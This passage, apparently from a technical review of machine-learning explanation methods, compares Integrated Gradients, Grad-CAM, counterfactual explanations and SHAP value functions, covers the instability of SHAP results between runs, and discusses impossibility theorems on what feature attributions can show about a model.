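In this formula, x′ is the baseline and α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For the product model, the inputs at any point on the line are 2α and 3α. The gradient for x₁ equals the current value of x₂, which averages 1.5, and multiplying by 2 gives a score of 3. The gradient for x₂ averages 1, and multiplying by 3 also gives 3. The scores add up to 6, the model's output. In the network with the flat section, the gradient is 1 for half of the line and 0 for the rest, so the input's score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the full output.

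The scores always add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this completeness, and it corresponds to local accuracy in SHAP. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the right value. With 20 points, their formula gives the product model's inputs 3.15 each, a total of 6.3. If the total is too far off, the user can add more points.

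Integrated Gradients and SHAP agree on the product model, but they can differ on other models because they move from the baseline to the input in different ways. The Shapley calculation switches one input at a time and averages over every order, while Integrated Gradients moves all the inputs together. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of its two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). The first input is the smaller one all along the straight line between those points, so Integrated Gradients gives it the whole output of 1, while the Shapley calculation gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one result to the other seems "somewhat subjective".

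Integrated Gradients follows a straight line from the baseline to the input. The original argument for this choice was a proof that, among methods that follow a single path, only this one always treats interchangeable inputs equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They provide four new sets of axioms, each of which singles out Integrated Gradients within a class of attribution methods. As with SHAP, these proofs don't determine the baseline, which the user must choose.

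The choice of baseline often matters most. If the baseline for the product model is (1, 1) instead of (0, 0), the two inputs no longer tie but score 2 and 3. For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image, because it contains no objects and the network usually gives it a score near zero. But the formula multiplies by the difference between the input and the baseline, so a completely black pixel always scores zero against a black baseline. If a classifier recognised a black cat by its fur, the map could leave the fur blank. A baseline of random noise also contains no objects, but it would give different scores.

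Developers can still learn a good deal from the method. In a network that predicted what kind of answer a question called for, Sundararajan and colleagues found that the word "charles" counted as a sign of a yes-or-no question, which they presumably had not wanted the network to learn. Two related methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), pass the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer. According to the same paper, both can give different attributions to two networks that have the same output for every input, because the attributions depend on how each network is built.

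### Heat maps for images

For a photograph, attributions usually appear as a heat map, a layer of colour over the picture. The simplest way to produce one is occlusion, which covers part of the image and measures how the model's output changes. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across each photograph and recorded the classifier's output at every position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and "tennis ball" became the most likely label.

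A coloured region in an occlusion map means that covering it with a particular square patch changed the score. A different patch might give a different map, and *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a version that fills the patch with random pixels. If a classifier can recognise a dog from either its face or its tail, covering one at a time may barely change the score, and both will look unimportant. An unimportant region can also look important. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that a score may drop simply because the network was not trained on anything like the altered image.

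Grad-CAM is much faster, since it needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass through the network. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it for convolutional networks, which look for small visual patterns and combine them into larger ones. The last convolutional layer of such a network produces a stack of feature maps. Each is a coarse grid of numbers that shows where in the image a learned pattern appears. Grad-CAM uses them as follows:

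1. Choose a class, such as "dog", and compute the gradient of its score with respect to every cell of every feature map.
2. Average these gradients over each map. The average, αₖ, is the weight of map k.
3. Multiply each map Aₖ by its weight, add the results together and set any negative totals to zero, which gives ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ).
4. Stretch the resulting grid over the photograph and colour it.

For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" colours the cat and the map for "dog" colours the dog. Several earlier gradient methods produced almost identical maps for both. But the grid has only 14 by 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues mainly used, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of a 224-pixel-wide photograph. The map cannot show whether the classifier relied on the cat's whiskers or its nose. Step 3 also removes all evidence against the class, although reversing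 the sign of the gradients will show it. Maps from earlier layers separate the classes less well.

A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a network's prediction, but people still have to work out what in those parts mattered. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, and its heat maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The network was also misclassifying female doctors and male nurses, and in the training images 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Together with the maps, this led the researchers to conclude that the network had learned a gender stereotype. After they added more female doctors and male nurses to the training images, accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

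A heat map can highlight the right object even when the network did not predict that object's class. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat and a dog very slightly, so that the network classified it as an airliner with more than 99.99% confidence. The Grad-CAM maps for "cat" and "dog" still highlighted the right animals, although the network now gave both classes a probability of almost zero. The researchers present this as a sign of robustness, but those maps would be of little help to someone trying to understand the mistake, because they don't show why the network predicted "airliner".

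Heat maps from different methods often disagree about the same image. Across 2,510 images, the rank correlation between Grad-CAM and occlusion maps averaged 0.254, where 1 means both ranked the regions in the same order. Selvaraju and colleagues took this as evidence of Grad-CAM's faithfulness because most other methods scored lower, but the correlation is still weak.

### Counterfactual explanations

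A refused applicant can't learn from any of these scores which changes would have got her the loan. Wachter and colleagues show how badly an attribution can do at this, using the same one-input curve as for the straight-line fits. They wanted an input that would lower the score to −10. One of the lines gave −2.5, where the real score was 91.5. Searching the curve itself gave the correct input, 2.15.

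Their method, published in 2017, looks for the smallest change to the input that produces the desired output. It chooses an altered input c to minimise:

λ × (f(c) − t)² + d(x, c)

Here x is the applicant's actual data, t is the target output, such as a 20% risk, and d measures the distance between the actual and altered data. The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises changing the data too much. The program adjusts the input, not the model's parameters, using the same kind of optimiser that trains neural networks. It repeats the search with larger values of λ until the output is close enough to the target.

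The answer depends heavily on how the program measures distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their previous grade average (GPA), their score on the LSAT entrance exam and their race. They asked what changes would give each student an average prediction. The table shows the results for one Black student with a below-average prediction.

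| Distance measure | GPA | LSAT | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's actual data | 3.3 | 28.0 | Black |
| Squared differences | 5.3 | 28.9 | White |
| Squared differences, scaled by each feature's spread | 3.4 | 33.4 | White |
| Absolute differences, scaled by each feature's spread | 3.3 | 33.5 | White |

With unscaled differences, a one-point change in GPA counts as much as a one-point change in exam score, though GPAs cover a much smaller range. The search therefore raises the GPA to an absurd 5.3. Wachter and colleagues recommend scaled absolute differences, which tend to change only a few features. They also had to restrict race to 0 or 1, because the search had assigned it values such as −0.3.

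This counterfactual changes race, which is evidence that the network's prediction depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, since the counterfactuals for white students changed only the exam score even though they came from the same network.

Most predictions have many counterfactuals. Suppose the bank's model adds half a percentage point of risk for each point of debt ratio and two percentage points for each late payment. The applicant could lower her predicted risk from 31% to 20% with a debt ratio 22 points lower, or 18 points lower with one fewer late payment, or 14 points lower with two fewer. All three are correct, and which one is "nearest" depends on the distance measure. In a more complex model, the search can also stop at different answers depending on where it starts. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people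 several varied counterfactuals, since the nearest one may involve something they cannot change.

Their search also treats features as independent, so it might return a higher income without the change of job that would bring it about. The problem is worse with photographs, where the nearest image with a different label often looks identical to the original, because tiny changes to many pixels are enough to change the network's output. A person can learn almost nothing from such an image about what the classifier responds to.

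### The methods compared

Most of these methods are about a decade old, and they remain standard. In their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey single out Integrated Gradients, SHAP, LIME, Grad-CAM, LRP and DeepLIFT from the dozens of attribution methods proposed over the past decade. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) include counterfactuals among the common forms of explanation, along with attributions, similar examples and simple models that imitate the original. Sarpong and Commey chose papers for their contribution to the theory, so their survey is better evidence of what researchers study than of what companies use.

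| Method | Introduced | Question answered | Access needed | Reference point | Main free choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 2017 | How much did each feature move the output from its average? | Outputs; some versions use the model's structure | Average output over background data | Value function |
| LIME | 2016 | Which simple linear model best fits the outputs near this input? | Outputs | Copies with parts removed | Kernel width |
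| Gradient | By 2010 | How fast would the output change if an input changed slightly? | Gradients | None | Which output score to use |
| Gradient times input | 2010s | What would each input contribute if its gradient stayed the same down to zero? | Gradients | Zero | Where zero lies on each input's scale |
| Integrated Gradients | 2017 | How does the change in output from the baseline divide among the inputs? | Gradients | Baseline input | Baseline |
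| Occlusion | 2013 | How much does the score change when something covers this region? | Outputs | The uncovered image | Size and fill of the patch |
| Grad-CAM | 2016 | Where in the image is the evidence for this class? | Feature maps and gradients | None | Layer |
| Counterfactual explanation (Wachter and colleagues) | 2017 | What is the nearest input with the desired outcome? | Outputs; gradients speed up the search | Desired outcome | Distance measure |

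## What does it mean for SHAP to leave an input out?

To compute what a credit model would predict from debt alone, SHAP has to fill in the income field. The value function sets the rule for filling in that field.

Three rules for leaving an input out are common. In the formulas below, S is the set of known features and xₛ is the applicant's values for them. The subscript r marks the remaining features, X is a random row of the background data, and E is the average over such rows.

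- Baseline: v(S) = f(xₛ, bᵣ)
- Interventional: v(S) = E[f(xₛ, Xᵣ)]
- Conditional: v(S) = E[f(xₛ, Xᵣ) | Xₛ = xₛ]

Suppose only the applicant's debt is known. The baseline rule fills in one fixed income from a reference input b. The interventional rule fills in the income of each past applicant in the background data in turn and averages the model's outputs. The conditional rule does the same, but only with applicants who have the same debt.

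*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes interventional scores as the average of baseline scores computed with each background row as the baseline. Interventional and conditional scores are the same if the features are independent, but otherwise they generally differ. Interventional SHAP is also called "marginal" or "off-manifold", and conditional SHAP "observational" or "on-manifold", where the manifold is the region of possible inputs in which real data lie.

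### A model that ignores one input

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example small enough to work out by hand. The model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ returns its first input and ignores its second. In the data, each input is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the two always match. The table shows the value of each coalition for the input (1, 1).

| Known features | Interventional | Conditional |
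|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 1 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 1 |

The two rules differ only when x₂ alone is known. The interventional rule draws x₁ from all the data, where it averages 0.5. The conditional rule uses only rows in which x₂ is 1, and in those rows x₁ is always 1.

Under the interventional rule, x₁ contributes 0.5 whether it is added first or second, and x₂ always contributes nothing, so the scores are 0.5 and 0. Under the conditional rule, whichever input is added first contributes 0.5 and the other contributes nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each input 0.25, so x₂ gets half the credit even though the model never uses it.

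When x₁ is known to be 1, the interventional rule takes x₂ from the background, where half the values are 0, so it sometimes runs the model on (1, 0), a combination that never occurs in the data. This does no harm here because the model ignores x₂, but a model that used both inputs might return anything for a case unlike any it was trained on.

The scores also depend on the background data. Suppose an analyst switches to a background in which 90% of the rows are (1, 1) and the rest are (0, 0), so that x₁ averages 0.9. The interventional score of x₁ falls from 0.5 to 0.1, although the model and the input have not changed. The conditional scores fall from 0.25 to 0.05 each. With a single baseline of (0, 0), x₁ would score 1, and with a baseline of (1, 1) it would score 0. All of these figures are valid, because they compare the same output with different references.

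### The case for following the model

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional rule in 2017. Conditional averages are hard to compute, so they assumed that features were independent and used interventional averages as an approximation. Other researchers then tried to improve on the approximation. Janzing and colleagues thought this was a step backwards, because they considered interventional averages the right quantity to compute.

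They distinguish a feature of the person from the number typed into the model. An applicant's income may be related to her debt, but the number in the income field affects the output only through the model's own calculation. To measure that effect, an analyst should set some fields by hand and leave the rest as they would normally be. The analyst learns nothing about the other fields by doing this, so there is no reason to restrict them to matching applicants. The rule is called interventional because the analyst sets fields by hand, although this happens inside the computer and nobody's income changes. The rule is practical because the analyst doesn't need to know how income and debt affect each other in the world.

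Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on the records of 442 diabetes patients. The model had ten features available but used only three: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. Conditional SHAP, applied directly to the data set, also gave nonzero scores to the other seven. An auditor who had required a model to ignore a feature could wrongly conclude from such a score that the model was using it.

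Small changes in the data can also erase the differences between features' scores. If every measurement is precise enough to be unique, no other patient shares a value with the patient being explained. The first feature added then gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders gives every feature the same score. Sundararajan and Najmi could produce this result by adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data. Counting patients with similar values as matches makes the scores less sensitive to noise, but they then depend on how similar the values have to be.

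Sundararajan and Najmi prefer the baseline rule, which always gives a score of zero to features the model does not use. They prove a uniqueness result for it, separate from the theorem behind SHAP. An analyst who uses the rule still has to choose the baseline.

### The case for following the data

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, object that interventional SHAP scores depend on how a model behaves on inputs it will never receive. In the two-input example, a second model, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂), returns the same output as the first on every real input, because x₁ and x₂ are always equal. But it returns 11 for (1, 0) and −10 for (0, 1), and the interventional average includes these impossible inputs. The interventional scores for (1, 1) therefore become 5.5 and −5, while the conditional scores are still 0.25 each.

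This can matter in a discrimination audit. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The two networks made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data, but the new network's interventional score for sex was zero. The conditional scores for the two networks were similar. Other features in the census data carry information about a person's sex, and the new network could presumably use them instead.

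Janzing and colleagues could rightly reply that zero is the correct score for an input the network no longer uses. But an auditor usually wants to know whether a model treats men and women differently, which can't be determined from the zero score. Conditional SHAP has the opposite problem, since a feature can get a high score merely because it correlates with something the model uses legitimately.

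In another test, Frye and colleagues generated 10,000 records with 20 features each. In 99% of them, all the features were noisy readings of the same hidden value. In the other 1%, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. They trained a model that detected these outliers perfectly, and they counted an explanation as wrong if the five odd features did not get the five highest scores. Interventional SHAP was wrong for a quarter of the outliers when the readings had very little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional SHAP was wrong far less often. This test is particularly hard for the interventional rule, because mixing values from different records creates the kind of mismatch that the model was trained to detect.

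Interventional SHAP has a related problem with features calculated from other features. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a feature that is the product of two others. A credit model that takes income, debt and debt ratio would have the same problem. When SHAP keeps an applicant's income and debt but leaves out the debt ratio, the interventional rule fills in other people's debt ratios, so it runs the model on figures that contradict each other.

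### Choosing by purpose

Chen and colleagues argue that both rules are useful and that the choice depends on whether an analyst wants to be "true to the model" or "true to the data". They tested this with one experiment for each purpose.

The first used a logistic regression trained on loans from the LendingClub website to predict default. Each applicant's features were ranked by SHAP score, and up to ten of them were changed to their average values in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This supports using interventional SHAP to study a particular model, but the result was close to guaranteed because, in a linear model, a feature's interventional score is exactly how much setting that feature to its average changes the output. Applicants also can't change some features, such as age.

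In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso model, which tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. If the model uses the wrong gene, interventional SHAP gives the right one no credit. Conditional SHAP shares the credit across the group, and found more of the 40 genes. A biologist choosing genes for further tests would probably prefer the longer list of candidates, even though the scores can't identify the gene that causes the response.

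Interventional SHAP also found more of the true genes when it explained an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features, rather than the Lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, whereas the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop.

Some researchers reject this division. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) argues that conditional scores can be true to both the model and the data if the analyst separates the part due to the model from the part due to correlations. In the two-input example, the 0.25 for x₁ would come from the model and the 0.25 for x₂ from its correlation with x₁, a difference that the totals alone would not show.

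Kumar and colleagues are more pessimistic and call the choice between the two rules a catch-22. They point out that the interventional rule creates contradictory inputs, while conditional scores depend on which features the analyst includes in the explanation. In the earlier loan example, income scored 0.30 and debt 0.20, and the two features were independent. Now suppose the bank's file lists debt twice, in dollars and in euros. The second figure adds no information, and the predictions stay the same. But recording debt twice raises the conditional score for income to 0.33 and lowers the total for debt to 0.17, or 0.08 for each figure.

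The same thing could happen in a fairness audit if a sensitive feature had a close proxy. Two auditors of the same model could report different scores for the sensitive feature, depending on whether they included the proxy. Interventional SHAP avoids this particular problem, since a proxy that the model doesn't use gets a score of zero and doesn't change the other scores.

*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes a middle way, a value function that multiplies the model's output by the probability of the filled-in input so that impossible combinations contribute nothing. The scores then add up to a difference between predictions multiplied by probabilities, rather than a difference between the predictions themselves. This would be hard to explain to an applicant.

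### What the SHAP software does

Most users never choose between interventional and conditional scores, because the SHAP package sets this for them. Its KernelSHAP explainer computes interventional scores, even though Lundberg and Lee's definition of SHAP values is conditional.

For decision trees, the package's default depends on whether the user supplies background data. It computes interventional scores if they do, and otherwise averages by training proportions, as in the earlier TreeSHAP example. The second method used to be standard for trees, but Janzing and colleagues noted in 2019 that the package's tree explainer had moved to the interventional rule.

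Researchers disagree about how to classify the older method. Kumar and colleagues class it as conditional, but Frye and colleagues found that its scores were closer to interventional ones. Lundberg told Sundararajan and Najmi that it assumed "the distribution generated by the tree". In the two-input example, a tree that returns x₁ doesn't need to test x₂, so this method gives x₁ a score of 0.5 and x₂ a score of 0, the same as interventional SHAP. Neither option for trees gives conditional SHAP in the strict sense.

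Computing conditional scores requires estimating how the features depend on each other. This is a second modelling problem, and errors in it will affect the scores even if the original model is simple. Chen and colleagues assumed that the features followed a multivariate normal distribution, and Frye and colleagues trained neural networks. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses models already trained on many other tables. It calls the conditional form standard in research on Shapley explanations, although the most popular software computes something quite different.

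### Adding causal knowledge

Neither rule accounts for why two features are correlated. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that receives the season and the temperature but uses only the temperature to predict bicycle rentals. Interventional SHAP gives the same explanation for an autumn day and a winter day that are both 13°C, although that is cool for the autumn day and warm for the winter one. Most people would want the season to get some credit, since it affects the temperature.

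Causal Shapley values use this value function:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(Xₛ = xₛ)]

The computer scientist Judea Pearl's term "do" means setting the known features in the real world and letting the other features respond. If someone could change the season, the temperature would change too, but changing the temperature would not change the season. Janzing and colleagues also use "do" to justify the interventional rule, but they apply it to the numbers entered into the model, which do not affect each other.

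Asymmetric Shapley values, which Frye had proposed in 2019 with Feige and Rowat, keep the conditional rule but average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. The season therefore always comes before the temperature and gets the credit for everything it reveals about the temperature.

The table shows the results of all four methods for the model that returns x₁ and ignores x₂. Each cell gives the scores of x₁ and x₂ for the input (1, 1). The data and the model are the same throughout, and only the reason for the correlation changes.

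| Method | x₁ causes x₂ | x₂ causes x₁ | A hidden factor causes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 |
| Conditional | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| Asymmetric | 0.5 and 0 | 0 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| Causal | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.5 and 0 |

When x₂ causes x₁, as the season affects the temperature, asymmetric Shapley values give all the credit to x₂, the original cause. Causal Shapley values split it equally because they also count the order in which x₁ is set first. Heskes and colleagues think either answer could be right, depending on the context. But they object to the asymmetric scores when a hidden factor causes both inputs, because changing x₂ would then have no effect on x₁ and so none on the output.

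Asymmetric scores can also change because of a causal link that has no effect. Heskes and colleagues consider a network that outputs 1 if exactly one of two independent inputs is 1. When the output is 1, each input scores 0.25. If the analyst declares that the first input comes before the second, the scores become 0 and 0.5, even though the first has no influence on the second. Favouring causes in this way means giving up the symmetry axiom.

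Both methods need information that the data cannot supply, because the data are identical in all three columns of the table. A complete causal diagram would be enough but is rarely available. Asymmetric values can work with a partial order of causes. So can a version of causal values from Heskes and colleagues, but the analyst must also say whether features in the same group influence each other or share a hidden cause. A bank would have trouble saying this about income and debt, because low income can lead to debt, debt can make it harder to earn more, and illness can cause both. Kumar and colleagues see the sensitivity of asymmetric scores to such assumptions as a serious limitation. Researchers are still working on causal variants, and *cc-Shapley* (2026) notes that the effects of interventions remain harder to obtain than ordinary conditional averages, which an analyst can estimate by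 training a model on the data.

### Different scores from the same program

Running SHAP twice can produce two different explanations, even after an analyst has chosen a value function. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens.

They used four data sets: census records of income in Virginia (45,960 people), two sets of credit records (988 people in Germany and 45,000 from a contest called Give Me Some Credit), and medical records of 392 women for predicting diabetes. They trained five types of model on each data set, from single decision trees to a transformer (a kind of neural network) adapted for tables. They kept each trained model fixed and explained every test case five times, drawing a new random sample of 100 background rows for each run. They chose 100 because SHAP's tutorials often use that number. Separately, they retrained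 the models with different random seeds to see how much the explanations changed.

The model predicted a 94% probability that one German applicant was a bad credit risk. In one run, the three most important features were the size of the loan, the number of existing credits and the length of the loan. In another, they were savings, the state of the applicant's current account and credit history. The number of existing credits ranked second in one run and eleventh in another. This applicant was an extreme case. For the median applicant in the German data, three features stayed near the top in nearly every run.

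The transformer's explanations varied far more on the contest data, where two runs ranked different features first in 42.9% of comparisons, against 4.4% on the German data and 5.9% on the diabetes data. For about two-thirds of the people in the contest data, the five runs did not all rank the same feature first. Explanations could be unstable even when the prediction was confident.

Sampling error can explain much of this. In the two-input example, the interventional score of x₁ is 1 minus its average in the background data. If the background is a random sample of 100 rows, that average typically differs from the true value of 0.5 by about 0.05, and the score moves by the same amount. This error can easily reverse the order of the top two features if the next one scores 0.48, but hardly matters if it scores 0.2. Hwang and colleagues found that the scores usually changed little between runs,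 so checking only the size of the changes would have missed most of the changes in rank.

A larger background makes SHAP's results more consistent between runs. With 100 background rows, the transformer's three leading features on the contest data differed between runs in 49% of comparisons, but with 1,600 rows they differed in only 19%. On the diabetes data, the disagreement practically disappeared once the whole training set served as the background. It persisted on the German data, probably because SHAP was also sampling coalitions. With 16 features there are 65,536 coalitions, and the program tried at most 1,024. Hwang and colleagues could not fully control this second source of randomness, so their results for the German data reflect both sources. The contest data have only ten features, so 1,024 coalitions cover every combination, which suggests that the background was the main cause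 there.

Retraining the model also changed the explanations, generally more than resampling the background did on the two small data sets and less on the two large ones. This makes sense because a model trained on a few hundred people changes more when retrained than one trained on tens of thousands.

Hwang and colleagues found that explanations hardly varied from run to run when the background was a fixed summary of the data, such as 100 typical rows found by a clustering program. However, these explanations often differed from those based on the full training data. For a decision tree on the contest data, the three leading features differed from the full-data ones in 89% of comparisons when the background was clustered, and in only 6% when it was a random sample. Clustering had changed the reference against which the scores were measured. Conditional SHAP did not remove the variation between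 runs. On the diabetes data, repeated estimates for the transformer disagreed about the leading feature in 5.2% of comparisons, compared with 7.1% for interventional SHAP.

Hwang and colleagues recommend running SHAP several times and reporting the range of each feature's score and rank. This can be slow, as one run over the 9,000 test cases in the contest data took about 24 hours on a data-centre graphics processor. But explaining the decision on a single applicant five times would take less than a minute at that rate, so a bank has little excuse for relying on one run when it explains a refusal to an applicant.

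### Reporting the choices

Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions and that a score means little without them. Their survey, from July 2026, ends with a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions, which is meant to bring those assumptions into the open. They group the assumptions under five choices:

- The value function, which says what it means for a feature to be absent.
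- The reference against which the method compares the prediction.
- The path from the reference to the input, for methods such as Integrated Gradients.
- The distribution of altered inputs, for methods such as LIME.
- The conservation rule, which says what quantity a method such as LRP passes back through a network.

For SHAP, the first two matter most. The bank in the earlier example would have to say that its chart shows interventional scores and compares the applicant with all past applicants. Hwang and colleagues' results suggest also reporting the number of background rows, how the bank chose them, and how much the scores changed between runs.

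With this information, another analyst could repeat the calculation and check whether a different background changes the result. The information would not show whether the bank had chosen the right value function. Even if a bank disclosed every detail of an interventional analysis that gave sex a score of zero, readers would still need to know that a zero score does not rule out discrimination through other features.

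## What can be concluded about a model from its attributions?

Even after an analyst has chosen a value function and background data and computed every SHAP score exactly, she may be unable to tell from a score how the model would respond to a change in the input. Three models, each with a single input, x, show why. In the data, x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the analyst wants to explain the prediction for x = 0.75.

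- Model A returns x.
- Model B returns 0.25 if x is below 0.5, and 1.5 − x otherwise.
- Model C returns 0.75 if x is below 0.5, and x otherwise.

| Model | Output at 0.75 | Average output | SHAP score | Output at 0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.76 |

When a model has only one input, x, the SHAP score for x is the model's output minus its average output, and interventional and conditional SHAP give the same result. The score for x is 0.25 in both model A and model B, although a small rise in x raises A's output and lowers B's. Model C responds to small changes in x exactly as A does, but the score for x in C is zero.

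Half of each average comes from inputs below 0.5, and the model's outputs there don't affect how it responds near 0.75. If model C returned another number c for those inputs, its score would be 0.375 − 0.5c. As c rises from 0 to 1, the score falls from 0.375 to −0.125, while the model keeps the same upward slope at 0.75. Replacing x with 1.5 − x in the upper half gives the same range of scores with a downward slope.

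### What "no better than random guessing" means

The same problem affects far more complex models. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that in a sufficiently flexible family of models, any score for a feature is compatible with any behaviour of the model near the input.

Their theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Completeness, as before, means the scores add up to the right total. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate effects, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get as the model's only input.

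The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value, and that at least one training example in the baseline data lies outside the range of changes the user is asking about. Finally, it assumes that the family of models can combine any behaviour within that range with a few straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size can do this, but linear models cannot, because their slope is the same everywhere.

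Suppose a user must decide from a feature's score whether raising the feature would raise or lower the model's output. Any rule has a worst-case success rate among models whose output rises, and another among models whose output falls. Tossing a coin has a success rate of 50% in both groups, while always answering "it rises" has rates of 100% and 0%. Both rules total 100%, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule based on the score can achieve a higher total. This is because such a rule must give the same answer for models with the same score, such as models A and B.

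The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that such judgements are correct, but in practice fewer than half of them may be wrong, since training might rarely produce a model like B.

Errors can be common even among very simple models. One example is the curve ax² − x at x = 1, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution and the baseline values have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.75. The SHAP score is 0.25a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1, so their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens about 31% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues put the error rate between 25% and 50% for a family of similar curves.

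The theorem needs a flexible family of models, but the particular models that cause the trouble can be as simple as two straight lines, as models A and B show. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023), which proposes scoring groups of features together, nevertheless describes the theorem as a result about complex functions. It presents its own impossibility result as more surprising because that result needs only a simple function and a single group of correlated features.

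### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether networks trained on real data behave well enough for the scores to be useful. They trained ten networks on each of eight data sets: five tables, on subjects such as credit approval and the origin of wines, and three collections of small images. For 20 test cases per data set, they moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the outputs. They then checked whether they could predict from the scores if the output was higher on average after raising the feature than after lowering it, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature.

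SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On some tabular datasets, plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input) did much better. This makes sense because the test concerned small changes, which gradients measure directly. At x = 0.75, the gradient is 1 for models A and C and −1 for model B. On the images, all the methods were close to guessing.

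These results are good evidence against a common way of reading SHAP scores, but weaker evidence that the scores contain no information about the model. Bilodeau and colleagues predicted the direction of a feature's effect by checking whether its score was above a threshold. With a threshold of zero, this rule fails even for a linear model, because the score and the weight have opposite signs for everyone whose value for the feature is below average. An analyst who knew that the model was linear could still recover the weight exactly by dividing the score by the difference between the feature's value and its average.

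The image tests are also hard to interpret because each "feature" was a single pixel. People usually look at heat maps for regions, and changing one pixel slightly may have almost no effect on the model's output, leaving little to predict.

### Running the model instead

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model to answer it. One extra run at 0.76 distinguishes model A from model B. Similarly, a bank that wants to know whether a lower debt ratio would help an applicant can reduce the ratio in her record by five points and rerun the model.

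The number of model runs needed to check whether a feature affects the output depends on how sharply the output can change with that feature. Suppose the output can never change by more than the feature does, and the user wants to know whether changing the feature by up to 5% could move the output by 1%. By Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, trying five random values detects such an effect more than 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm. For ten features changing together, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, the test needs about 20,000 runs.

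Analysts often don't know how steeply a neural network's output can change, and a decision tree's output has no limit on steepness because it jumps. They also have to know what to test. A developer who has never noticed the watermark will not test it, but might see it highlighted on a heat map. She could then run the model directly to check whether the watermark affects its output.

People do treat scores as answers to such questions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 paper in *Nature* on eligibility rules for cancer trials. The paper concluded that rules with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on the trial's measure of patient survival. The theorem does not directly apply here, because it concerns features with more than a few possible values, and a trial either applies a rule or drops it. But a Shapley value of zero can also mislead when a feature has only two possible values.

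### Sufficient reasons

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compares Shapley values with what logically guarantees a prediction. A minimal sufficient reason, which the paper calls an abductive explanation, is a set of features whose current values guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. Dropping any feature from the set would lose the guarantee. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one such set, and irrelevant otherwise.

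The earlier loan tree gave a risk of 0.80 to applicants with both low income and high debt, and 0.20 to everyone else. For an applicant with both, the only minimal sufficient reason is the two features together. For an applicant with a higher income and high debt, income alone guarantees the 0.20, so her debt is irrelevant, although SHAP gives it a score of +0.05.

Relevance can also be described in terms of changes to the prediction. A feature is relevant exactly when it belongs to some minimal set of features that could change the prediction if their values changed, so an irrelevant feature is never a necessary part of such a change.

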